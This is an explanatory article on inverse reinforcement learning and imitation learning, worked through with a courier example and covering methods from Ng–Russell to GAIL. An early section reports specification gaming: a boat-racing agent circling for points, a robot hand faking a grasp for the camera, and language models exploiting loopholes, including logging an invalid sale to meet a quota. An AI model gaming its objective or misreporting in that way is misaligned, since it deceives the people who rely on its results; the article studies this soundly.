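# Learning from demonstrations as a way to specify AI goals: inferring preferences and building better policies

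## Demonstrations, policies and reward functions

Learning from demonstrations is a family of methods in artificial intelligence and robotics in which a system learns a task by observing a demonstrator, who may be a person or another agent. Some methods train the system to repeat what the demonstrator did in each situation. Others use the demonstrator's behaviour to infer a numerical score for what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, then look for behaviour that scores well. Researchers call this inference inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a score and finds high-scoring behaviour by trial and error. Inferring the aim is harder than copying the actions, but a system that has inferred the aim could in principle pursue it better than the demonstrator does. Some researchers hope to extend the idea from single tasks to human values in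 general.

Several fields arrived at the problem separately. Control theorists trace "inverse optimal control" to work by Rudolf Kalman in 1964, and economists estimate people's preferences from sequences of choices under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the economic and machine-learning literatures and conclude that the two have converged on similar mathematics. In machine learning, the starting point is *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), by the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. They posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, and meant the solution to be used for teaching a machine a skill and for finding out what a natural system is optimising.

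### Why give a goal by example

People can demonstrate many things that they cannot write down. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) gives the example of a legged robot crossing very rough ground. A human expert can operate the robot remotely and choose each footstep, but these choices are hard to capture in a simple set of hand-written rules.

Listing what matters in a task is often easier than deciding how much each item matters. Abbeel and Ng (2011), in the encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list some of what a good driver balances: speed, following distance, choice of lane, how often to change lane, and distance from the kerb. Most drivers could write that list, but a scoring rule also needs a number for each item, and few drivers could say how many seconds of delay they would accept to avoid one lane change. Alexander (2018), in *Learning from humans*, an introduction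 to the subject, asks the reader to imagine deciding exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs. Abbeel and Ng report that engineers often spend significant effort adjusting such numbers until the best-scoring behaviour is the one they had in mind.

When a reward function is wrong, a capable optimiser tends to find the error. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a well-known case from 2016. Researchers trained a system to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and used the in-game score as its reward, assuming that a system that scored well would also finish the race. But the game also awards points for hitting targets along the course. The system found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, timing each loop to hit them as they came back. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but it still outscored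 human players by about 20 percent on average. This is called reward hacking, or specification gaming, and large language models do it too. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested frontier models in eight settings that each contained a loophole. In most of the settings, every model exploited the loophole at least some of the time. In one setting, the model had to report sales and could reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale.

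Someone who steers the boat round the course and over the finish line shows that finishing matters, even if they never think to say so. This makes demonstrations attractive, but it does not prevent exploitation. Once a machine infers a score from human input and begins to optimise it, it can exploit errors in that score just as it can exploit errors in a hand-written one. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which people compared video clips of a robot hand, and the system inferred a reward from their judgements. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping the object.

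### The vocabulary of sequential decisions

To say what "doing well" means, researchers use a standard model of decisions that follow one another in time, the Markov decision process (MDP).

A *state*, s, describes the situation at one moment in enough detail that knowing more about the past would not help predict what comes next. For a delivery driver, it might include the current junction, the destination and the traffic. An *action*, a, is something the agent can do in that state, such as turning left. Transition probabilities, p(s′ | s, a), give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. A *reward function*, r(s, a), scores each action in each state, and a cost is a negative reward. The reward in chess is easy to write down, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Rawat and Rust contrast this with cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, for which nobody has a ready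 formula.

The last ingredient is a *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times its face value, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 that arrives in three steps counts as 7.29. The *return* is the discounted total:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

States, actions, transition probabilities, reward function and discount factor together make up the MDP.

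A *policy*, π(a | s), is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in each state. The world or the policy itself may be random, so the standard measure of a policy is its expected return. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state. If the transition probabilities are available, a computer can calculate an optimal policy, which is called planning. Otherwise, reinforcement learning approximates one by trial and error.

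In most real tasks there are far too many states to give each its own reward. The usual remedy is to describe behaviour by a few *features*, measurable properties such as speed or distance from the kerb, and to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a)

Each φ is a feature, and each w is a weight that sets how much the feature matters and in which direction. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) makes this assumption, with the features known and the weights unknown. The return from a whole stretch of behaviour is then the same weighted sum applied to the (discounted) feature totals, so two trips with equal totals are equally good, whatever happened along the way. A learner cannot assign a weight to anything the feature list omits, and Rawat and Rust note that real lists inevitably miss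 things the expert cared about.

### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

Behavioural cloning treats a demonstration as a set of worked examples. Each example pairs a state with the action the demonstrator took there, and supervised learning fits a policy that predicts the action from the state, without using a reward. Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN system of the late 1980s, which Bagnell regards as the seminal work in the field, applied this method to steering. Pomerleau drove a vehicle while a computer paired coarse camera images with steering angles, and a small neural network learned to predict the angle from the image.

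Behavioral cloning is simple and needs neither a model of the world nor any practice in it. Its best-known weakness is that errors compound. A small mistake takes the clone slightly off the demonstrator's path, into states that the recording hardly covers, where it is more likely to make another. If it errs with probability ε per step on the demonstrator's own states, it would make about εT mistakes over T steps if errors did not compound, but the number can grow in proportion to εT². With a 1 percent error rate and 100 steps, that could mean about a hundred mistakes instead of one. Bagnell describes a driving game in which a cloned controller failed three or four times a lap, even with more data. Failures fell close to zero in a variant where the teacher kept supplying the right steering angle while the learner drove. Compounding error is therefore a good argument against naive copying but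 a weaker one for inferring rewards, because this kind of ongoing correction can fix the problem without inferring rewards.

A more basic limitation is that cloning does not distinguish departures from the demonstration that matter from those that don't. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an agent moves along a track with three rows and the goal is to stay out of the bottom one. The expert always keeps to the middle. Suppose the learner tends to slip down one row at the second step. It would do better to move up at the first step, so that a slip would land it in the middle row. A clone goes straight, as the expert did, and a slip puts it in the bottom row for the rest of the run. Moving up and moving down are equally wrong as copies of "straight ahead", so distinguishing them requires something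 like a reward.

In IRL, the learner first infers a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal or nearly so. It then plans, or runs reinforcement learning, with that reward, and the resulting policy need not match the demonstrator's action for action. This takes far more resources than cloning, because the learner needs a model of the environment or the chance to practise in it, and the usual algorithms solve a new reinforcement learning problem each time they revise the inferred reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that in the worst case the practice required grows exponentially with the length of the task. They find it odd to reduce imitation, a fairly easy problem, to repeatedly solving a hard one. They reduce the amount of practice needed by starting the learner from states that the expert visited.

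Ng and Russell still prefer the reward, on the grounds that it is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". They presented this as the presupposition on which the whole field of reinforcement learning rests and did not prove it, so succinctness, robustness and transferability are worth examining separately.

A reward function can be more succinct than a policy. In a town with 1,000 junctions, a table that gives the best turn at every junction for every destination has a million entries, while a reward function based on travel time and rough roads has two weights. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage, because the weights are useless without a map and a planner to turn them into directions. Reward functions can also be large. Rawat and Rust describe work on Google Maps in which researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips,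 using a reward function with 360 million parameters. The resulting routes improved the researchers' measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Such a reward function is still succinct in the sense that it serves for every journey.

I think the argument from transfer is the stronger of the two, because it concerns what happens when the world changes.

If one road closes, the table of turns is wrong wherever it relied on that road, but the two weights still hold and the planner can work out new directions. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits Russell with this point and adds that even slight changes in the environment, such as noisier transitions, are enough to make a policy wrong while the reward function still holds. Rawat and Rust cite an experiment with a simulated four-legged "ant" that learned to walk from demonstrations. When the experimenters disabled two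 of its legs, a policy trained to be indistinguishable from the demonstrator's policy failed completely. A reward inferred from the same kind of data produced a new crawling gait when it was optimised afresh in the damaged body.

However, a learned reward transfers only if it captures a stable preference, according to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes. A reward that reflects one city's congestion or the quirks of its sensors will be misleading in another city. Demonstrations in a single environment also do not fully determine the reward, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, so a learner may settle on a reward that fits all the demonstrations but goes wrong elsewhere.

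### A courier and three trips

For example, a courier might carry a fragile parcel from a depot to the same address three times. Each trip has two features, its duration in minutes and the number of jolts to the parcel.

| Trip | Minutes | Jolts | True cost to the courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 6 | 36 |
| B | 30 | 4 | 38 |
| C | 36 | 2 | 40 |
| Average | 30 | 4 | 38 |

The true cost is the number of minutes plus twice the number of jolts, so the courier would accept up to two extra minutes to spare the parcel one jolt. The corresponding reward function has a weight of −1 on minutes and −2 on jolts, and discounting can be left out (γ = 1) because the trips are so short. A learner sees the minutes and jolts but not the last column.

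By the courier's own standard, A was the best trip and C the worst. A courier who always acted on that standard would have driven A every time, so trips B and C were mistakes. Going from A to B, or from B to C, avoids two jolts but adds six minutes. That is three minutes per jolt, and the courier thinks avoiding a jolt is worth only two. But we can't work out that two-minute value from the first two columns. If a jolt had mattered as much as four minutes, the totals would have been 48, 46 and 44, and C would have been the best trip.

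A perfect clone would make each of the three trips as often as the courier did, including the mistakes, at an average cost of 38. How could a learner that saw only these trips find a better one, and how would it know it was better?

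## How a reward function is inferred from behaviour

To look for a better trip, the learner must first infer what the courier wanted, which requires an assumption about how well the courier drove. If every trip was the best available, each one is direct evidence of the courier's preferences. If some trips were mistakes, the learner should give them less weight, but it can't identify them from the minutes and jolts alone. The main IRL methods differ mostly in what they assume about how well the demonstrator performed.

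### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

Ng and Russell's 2000 method makes the strongest assumption, that the demonstrator's policy is optimal. In its basic form, the learner is given the policy's action in every state and all the transition probabilities. It looks for a reward R(s) for each state such that no other policy yields more reward than the observed one.

There are far too many policies to compare one by one, but it is enough to check single departures. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s for someone who follows the demonstrator's policy π. If it never pays to take a different action once and then go back to π, no other policy can do better. The reward for the current state is the same whatever the action, so only the next state matters:

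Σ p(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), for every state s and action a

V depends on the unknown R, but in a simple way. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows, V = R + γP_πV, where P_π is the table of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's actions. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Substituting this into the inequality gives the condition that Alexander quotes in The Gradient:

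(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Each of these constraints is linear in R, so a computer can use linear programming, a fast and standard technique, to search the rewards that satisfy them.

Many reward functions always fit the demonstrated behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore added a rule for choosing among them. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the rule maximises the gap in value between the demonstrator's action and the next-best action, summed over all states, while favouring small rewards. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) add that the rewards need a cap, because otherwise the program could widen the gap without limit by scaling them up.

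A simplified version of the courier example shows what the constraints and the rule each contribute. Suppose the courier had driven trip A every time, and let m and j be the weights on a minute and a jolt, where a higher weight means the courier dislikes it more. A is at least as good as B if 24m + 6j ≤ 30m + 4j, which simplifies to j ≤ 3m, and the comparison with C gives the same result. So avoiding a jolt is worth at most three minutes to this courier, which is consistent with the true figure of two. With m and j both capped between −1 and 1, A's lead over B, 6m − 2j, is largest when m = 1 and j = −1, so the rule leads the learner to infer that the courier enjoys jolts. Adding a moderate penalty on large weights changes j to 0, which means jolts don't matter at all. The constraints were correct, so the error came from the rule for choosing among the rewards they allow.

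The three trips the courier actually made cause a different problem. If A, B and C are all optimal, they must all have the same reward, so j = 3m. The learner would infer that a jolt is exactly as bad as three minutes, because it would be treating two mistakes as deliberate choices.

### Matching the demonstrator's features

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng assumed only that the expert is trying to maximise a weighted sum of known features, "without necessarily succeeding". They sought only a policy that performs about as well as the expert's, and no longer tried to recover the true weights.

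Their method works with *feature expectations*, the discounted total of each feature that a policy collects on average:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

φ(s) lists all the feature values in state s, so μ(π) is also a list, with one total per feature. A policy's expected return is then w · μ(π), the sum of each total multiplied by its weight. The courier's feature expectations, estimated from the three trips, are 30 minutes and 4 jolts.

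The algorithm is a loop:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, as a vector of length at most 1, under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is no more than a small tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the list, and go back to step 2.

Suppose A, B and C are the only routes and the learner starts with "always C", which takes 36 minutes and has 2 jolts. The courier averages six minutes less and two jolts more, so the weights that most favour the courier reward short trips and, oddly, jolts. The best route under those weights is A. The courier's average is halfway between A and C, so no weights put the courier ahead of both, and the loop stops. If the learner tosses a coin between A and C before each trip, it will average 30 minutes and 4 jolts,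 the same as the courier.

A match in features guarantees a match in performance. Call the apprentice's policy π̃ and the expert's π_E, and suppose that their feature expectations are at most ε apart. If the true weights w* also have length at most 1, then

|V(π̃) − V(π_E)| = |w* · (μ(π̃) − μ(π_E))| ≤ ‖w*‖ × ‖μ(π̃) − μ(π_E)‖ ≤ 1 × ε = ε

where V is now the expected return of the whole policy. The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: multiplying two vectors in this way never gives more than the product of their lengths. The learner does not need to know w*, since the argument works for any weights of that length.

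Because of the absolute value, the bound has two sides:

V(π_E) − ε ≤ V(π̃) ≤ V(π_E) + ε

The apprentice performs about as well as the expert, and as ε shrinks to zero, so does any possible improvement over the expert. The coin-tossing learner has an average cost of 38, the same as the courier's, although driving A every time would lower it to 36.

However, the loop did find A. Abbeel and Ng prove that at least one policy on the unmixed list does no worse than the expert minus ε, and their guarantee doesn't limit how much better than the expert it can be. They suggest that a designer inspect the policies and pick one. The courier's list includes A, which is better than the courier's average, and C, which is worse. Only someone who knows how much a jolt matters can tell which is better, so the algorithm can produce a better policy without being able to identify it.

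In a driving simulator, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm learned to imitate both good and bad driving. One of the authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm learned from each recording. In the "nasty" style, the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible, and the measured collision feature was 0.117 for the human and 0.133 for the apprentice. In the "nice" style, it was 0 for the human and 0.0001 for the apprentice. In another style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars, but the algorithm learned a slightly positive weight on collisions, as if the driver had wanted them. Abbeel and Ng warn that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

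The method needs few demonstrations because the number that suffices grows with the number of features, not states. On a 128-by-128 grid, a handful of recorded runs brought the apprentice close to the expert's performance, while direct copying needed far more runs.

### Treating mistakes as noise

Matching features does not settle what the learner should do. It can match the courier's averages by always driving B, by tossing a coin between A and C, or by driving each route a third of the time. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing the distribution with the highest entropy, which means the one that spreads probability as evenly as it can while still matching the features. Any other choice would favour some paths for reasons that the features do not support. For the courier, it is a third for each route. When every action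 has a predictable result, the general solution has a simple form:

P(ζ) = exp(w · f(ζ)) / Z

Here ζ is a path, f(ζ) lists its feature totals, and Z is the sum of the exponentials over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path e (about 2.7) times as likely. A demonstrator in this model usually does well and makes small mistakes much more often than large ones.

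The learner picks the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. It can find them in small steps, because the slope of the log-probability with respect to each weight is the demonstrator's average total for that feature minus the model's. If the courier's trips have fewer jolts than the model predicts, the learner lowers the weight on jolts and tries again. It stops when the differences reach zero. The model's average feature totals then match the demonstrator's, so Abbeel and Ng's bound applies on both sides to a learner that samples its paths from this distribution. For the three courier trips, the fitted weights must give all the routes the same reward, which again means three minutes per jolt or no preference at all.

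Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns, and predicted the routes of 7,403 trips kept out of the training data. The predicted routes shared 78.8 percent of their distance with the real ones, compared with 75.3 percent for a maximum margin method and 72.4 percent for predicting the fastest route. This is good evidence that the model captures how drivers behave, but it does not test whether anyone could drive better than they did.

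Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), applied the exponential form to single actions instead of whole paths. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Then

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

with the sum running over all available actions b. Researchers call this *Boltzmann rationality*, after a formula of the same shape in physics. The number β expresses confidence in the demonstrator. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, whatever its value, and as β grows the demonstrator approaches the perfect one that Ng and Russell assumed. (*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* divides by β instead of multiplying, so there a larger β means more noise.)

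Suppose two actions have values 1 and 0, and β = 2. The probability of the better action is e² / (e² + 1) = 7.39 / 8.39, or about 88 percent. Now suppose the learner does not know which action is better. Under one possible reward function, "left" is worth 1 and "right" 0, and under the other the values are reversed. The learner begins with a 50 percent belief in each. Every time the demonstrator goes left, the odds in favour of the first reward function rise by a factor of e², or 7.39, which is the ratio of the probabilities of going left under the two reward functions. After three such choices the odds are 7.39³, about 403 to 1, and the learner's belief in the first reward function is 99.75 percent.

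That confidence depends on β. A demonstrator who chose by tossing a coin would go left three times in a row one time in eight, and after seeing this, a learner that assumed β = 2 would still assign a 99.75 percent probability to a preference for left. The model also treats mistakes as random and independent, so if a person makes the same mistake every time, the learner infers a preference.

In general the learner starts with a prior, P(R), a probability for each candidate reward function before it has seen any behaviour, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

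P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

The prior makes explicit the preference for some rewards over others that Ng and Russell's selection rule built into a formula. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the older method is a special case of theirs, in which the expert is perfect, the whole policy is known, and the prior favours rewards close to zero. Their method keeps the whole range of plausible rewards instead of a single guess. They also prove that a learner who is uncertain about the reward does best, on average, by planning for the mean of those rewards.

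The courier's learner might be undecided about whether a jolt is worth two minutes or four. Suppose each trip is a single choice whose value is minus its cost, and β = 1. If a jolt is worth two minutes, routes A, B and C cost 36, 38 and 40, and the courier would choose them 87, 12 and 2 percent of the time, after rounding. If a jolt is worth four minutes, the costs are 48, 46 and 44, and the percentages are reversed. One trip on each route is therefore equally likely in both cases, so the three trips leave the learner's belief at 50 percent for each possibility. At the mean value of three minutes per jolt, every route costs 42, and the learner has no reason to prefer any of them.

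One more trip on A would change this. That trip would be e⁴, or about 55, times as likely under the two-minute value, and would raise the learner's belief in that value to 98 percent. Planning with the mean reward, the learner would then drive A every time, at a true cost of 36. It would beat the courier because it would treat the trips on B and C as mistakes and not repeat them.

The courier's apparent slips may not have been mistakes. Economists who study dynamic choices use essentially the same exponential formula, according to Rawat and Rust, but they attribute the randomness to things that the person sees and the observer does not. The courier may have chosen C because of roadworks missing from the data, in which case C was the right choice that day. The formula fits the behaviour equally well under both explanations, but a learner that "corrects" the courier improves on the driving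 only if the variation came from mistakes.

The path model and the action model can also give different probabilities to the same path. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good paths between two points, two of which begin along the same road. The path model gives each path a probability of one third. The action model splits the probability equally at the first junction, so the separate path gets one half and the other two get one quarter each. When actions have uncertain results, the path model relies on the assumption that this uncertainty has little effect on behaviour. A later version, maximum causal entropy, avoids this assumption by making each action depend only on what has already happened.

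### Training a classifier to spot the learner

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why a learner whose goal is to act like the expert should spend computation on inferring a reward first. Their method, GAIL, alternates between training two neural networks, the learner's policy and a classifier. The classifier receives a state and an action and outputs D(s, a), the estimated probability that the pair came from the learner rather than the demonstrator. The learner's reward is −log D(s, a), which is high when the classifier estimates that the pair probably came from the demonstrator.

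Suppose a state–action pair makes up 3 percent of the learner's behaviour and 1 percent of the demonstrator's. The best classifier outputs 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75, and the reward is 0.29. If the percentages are swapped, the classifier outputs 0.25 and the reward is 1.39. The learner therefore shifts from pairs it produces too often to pairs it produces too rarely. When the two sets of behaviour have the same distribution, the best classifier outputs 0.5 for every pair, as the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also explains. The reward is then always 0.69, so it no longer favours any change in the learner's behaviour.

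At its ideal end point, GAIL also matches the demonstrator, but more strictly than Abbeel and Ng's apprentice does. The apprentice could match the courier by driving B every time, whereas GAIL would drive A, B and C a third of the time each. GAIL makes no assumption about the demonstrator's quality, because its target is the demonstrator's behaviour. Its final reward is also flat, so it contains no information about the task that someone could use to train a policy in a new setting.

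Ho and Ermon prove a more general result that links the methods. If maximum causal entropy IRL places no restriction on the reward function, then reinforcement learning on the inferred reward, with the same preference for high entropy, reproduces exactly how often the expert takes each action in each state. Without some restriction, a flexible reward function can therefore fit every mistake as though the expert had intended it. Restricting the reward to a few features, as Abbeel and Ng did, leaves the learner free to differ from the expert in everything else. The two approaches are still closely related. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an essay on the 2004 algorithm, treats the weights in its step 2 as a classifier that separates the expert from the policies found so far.

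GAIL imitated experts well when Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks. They had trained the experts by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward function. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70 percent of the expert's performance, on a scale where acting at random scores zero. On the hardest, controlling a simulated humanoid, it equalled the expert, while behavioural cloning stayed below 60 percent. Cloning did better on one task, a simple reaching movement. GAIL needed about as much practice in the environment as training the experts had.

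### Which methods researchers use now

Ng and Russell's linear programme is now important mainly as a foundation for later methods. The Brown University slides describe the version of the algorithm that works without a model of the environment as inefficient but an important first step. Maximum margin methods, which include Abbeel and Ng's, are still a standard part of teaching. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, describes them as highly effective when one reward function is clearly better than the alternatives, and presents maximum entropy methods for other cases.

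Maximum entropy IRL is still in use. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists margin-based, Bayesian and adversarial methods as alternatives but chooses maximum entropy because it allows for imperfect experts and randomness in the environment. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the 2008 formula for paths unchanged. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends the causal version to very large populations of interacting agents. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats fraudsters as the experts. It combines the maximum entropy model with feature matching and alternates between updating the reward and the policy.

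*A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) still describes GAIL as the best-known adversarial imitation method and lists several successors with the same design. Rawat and Rust count adversarial methods among those that can handle very large problems. The exponential choice rule is now used well beyond the papers that introduced it. Rawat and Rust describe soft Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning whose solution is a policy of this exponential form, as now prevalent in IRL.

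## What counts as a better policy and where improvement comes from

The courier's three trips had true costs of 36, 38 and 40, so "better than the courier" could mean several things. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) defines two standards. A policy beats the average demonstration if its expected return is higher than the demonstrations' mean return, and it beats the best demonstration if its expected return is higher than the highest return among them. For the courier, the first standard requires an average cost below 38 and the second requires one below 36. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter standard, Pareto dominance, which requires the learner to do at least as well as a demonstration on every feature and better on at least one. To dominate all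 three of the courier's trips, a route can take at most 24 minutes, as trip A did, and have at most 2 jolts, as trip C did.

Suppose the city has two more routes, D and E, that the courier never tried.

| Route | Minutes | Jolts | True cost | Beats the average (38)? | Beats the best (36)? | Dominates every trip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 6 | 36 | Yes | No | No |
| D | 25 | 5 | 35 | Yes | Yes | No |
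| E | 24 | 2 | 28 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A learner can beat the courier's average by repeating the courier's best choice, A, every time. To beat the best trip, it has to find a route the courier didn't drive, such as D. But D is a minute slower than A and has more jolts than B or C, so someone with different priorities might prefer one of the courier's trips.

The true reward determines the result of all these comparisons, but the learner never sees it. If the learner wrongly inferred that a jolt is as bad as four minutes, it would give D a penalty of 45 and C a penalty of 44, and so reject D even though D is better than every trip the courier made. It would still choose E, because E wins under any weights that count both minutes and jolts as bad. Pareto dominance is attractive because anyone can check it from the recorded features without knowing the weights. But the feature list has to be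 complete. If E crossed a toll bridge and the list left out tolls, E could dominate all three trips on the listed features and still be worse by the courier's standard.

Shah and colleagues defend the stricter standard with Herbert Simon's theory of satisficing, which says that people facing hard decisions look for an acceptable option rather than the best one. What counts as acceptable may change as a person gains experience or gets tired, so a learner that beats the average could still fall below what the demonstrator would have accepted on a particular occasion. If it dominates the demonstration from that occasion, its behaviour is acceptable whatever the exact weights are. However, a dominating policy may not exist. In a city where A, B and C are the only routes, none dominates another.

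Beating the best demonstration can also be impossible when outcomes depend partly on luck. Suppose traffic made route A take 20 minutes on half of all days and 28 on the rest. A demonstration on a good day would have a cost of 32, but driving A every day would have an average cost of 36. If A were the best route available, even an ideal learner would do worse on average than that one trip.

### Where improvement comes from

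A learner can do better than a person by not repeating the person's random mistakes. Suppose a task has ten independent steps and someone gets each one right 88 percent of the time, as in the earlier example of Boltzmann rationality. They get all ten right with probability 0.88¹⁰, or about 28 percent. A planner that has the right reward and whose actions have predictable results chooses the right action at every step, so it always completes the task.

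A clone that reproduces the person's choices in the same proportions also succeeds 28 percent of the time. But a clone that always takes the person's most common action succeeds every time, without any reward function. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove general versions of both results in *Transcendence*. When several experts all face the same situations, a model that exactly reproduces the mix of their choices can't outperform the best of them. But if a single expert is correct except for occasional choices made completely at random, a model that concentrates on its most probable outputs outperforms that expert.

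Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess by training networks to predict the next move in records of human games. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another on games by players rated up to 1300. When they almost always played their most probable move, both reached a rating of about 1500. Most of the gain came from much better play in a small share of positions. A third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players, which the researchers connect to a lack of diversity in the games. So a clone can remove slips where the right action is the most common one in the data. A reward function becomes useful where the demonstrations don't favor any one action.

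All of this fails if the errors are systematic. Suppose the person has a misconception about the tenth step and takes the wrong action there 88 percent of the time, but is as reliable as before on the other nine. They still complete the task about 4 percent of the time. A clone that always takes the most common action never completes it. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality also fails every time because it interprets the repeated mistake as a preference, and more recordings of the same person would only make it more confident in that interpretation.

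Pooling several people's behaviour helps if their misconceptions differ. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world. In one test, each expert had a random 20 percent of the facts right and the rest wrong, and a language model trained on the writing of 100 such experts answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones. Abreu and colleagues note that real non-experts often share their misconceptions, so a majority vote is unreliable. A model can still outperform every individual if people write mostly about what they know, because better-informed answers then make up more of the data.

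Planning is a different source of improvement, since it can produce behaviour that nobody demonstrated. With the right weights and a good map, a computer can compare every route in the city, including D and E, whereas the courier probably considered a few familiar ones. The two-sided bound on feature matching, which keeps a learner at the demonstrator's level, then no longer applies. There is some evidence that drivers plan in a limited way. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) compared models of how drivers choose routes. The most accurate model considered many paths for the first ten steps and only the best path after that. It was slightly more accurate than a model that considered all paths to the destination, and Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan carefully nearby and approximate the rest.

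Machines can also carry out a plan more precisely than people can. Shah and colleagues mention faster reactions, more precise control and lossless memory. *SAIL* (2025), a system for robotic manipulation, runs policies learned by imitation faster than the demonstrator moved, and adjusts the speed to the complexity of the motion. Across 12 tasks, it was up to 4 times as fast as the demonstrations in simulation and up to 3.2 times as fast on real robots. But a recording doesn't establish that faster is better, so the engineers supplied that judgement themselves. A surgeon and a warehouse worker might both move slowly, but only the warehouse worker would want a machine to speed up.

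Information from outside the demonstrations can improve a policy in other ways. The courier's learner could use a traffic feed to avoid roadworks, and could practise in the van to learn how hard it can brake before the parcel moves. Someone could also tell the learner which of the three trips was best. That would provide evidence for the true value of a jolt over a value of four minutes, which the trips alone could not provide.

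### How accurate the inferred reward must be

A planner that optimises an inferred reward will do better than the demonstrator only if the reward is accurate enough. Brown and colleagues prove a condition under which it is certain to beat the average demonstration. They write the true reward in each state as the inferred reward plus an error:

R*(s) = w · φ(s) + ε(s)

The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The learner's policy is then guaranteed to beat the average demonstration if

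J(π*) − J(D) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ)

J is the expected return under the true reward, π* is the optimal policy for that reward, and D is the set of demonstrations. The left-hand side is therefore the demonstrator's shortfall, which is the optimal policy's expected return minus the average return of the demonstrations.

On the right-hand side, ε_Φ measures how far the learner's policy is from the optimal policy, using the largest difference between their feature expectations on any single feature. The term ‖ε‖∞ is the largest error in the inferred reward in any state. Dividing by 1 − γ turns an error per step into an error over the whole task, because 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The factor of 2 covers the worst case, in which the errors make the optimal policy look worse than it is and the learner's policy look better than it is.

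The proof shows that the right-hand side is an upper limit on the learner's shortfall. If the demonstrator's shortfall exceeds this limit, the learner must be closer to the optimum than the demonstrator.

Suppose ε_Φ = 0.5 and the reward is wrong by at most 0.05 in any state. With γ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.1/0.1 = 1.5. With γ = 0.99, it is 0.5 + 0.1/0.01 = 10.5. The reward error contributes ten times as much to the second threshold because the learner looks ten times as far ahead.

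The condition can also be solved for how accurate the reward must be. With ε_Φ still 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the largest error must be below 0.025 for a demonstrator who falls short by 1, and below 0.005 for a better demonstrator who falls short by only 0.6. For the first demonstrator, raising γ to 0.99 lowers the limit to 0.0025. Improving on a good demonstrator, or improving in this way over a long horizon, therefore requires a more accurate reward.

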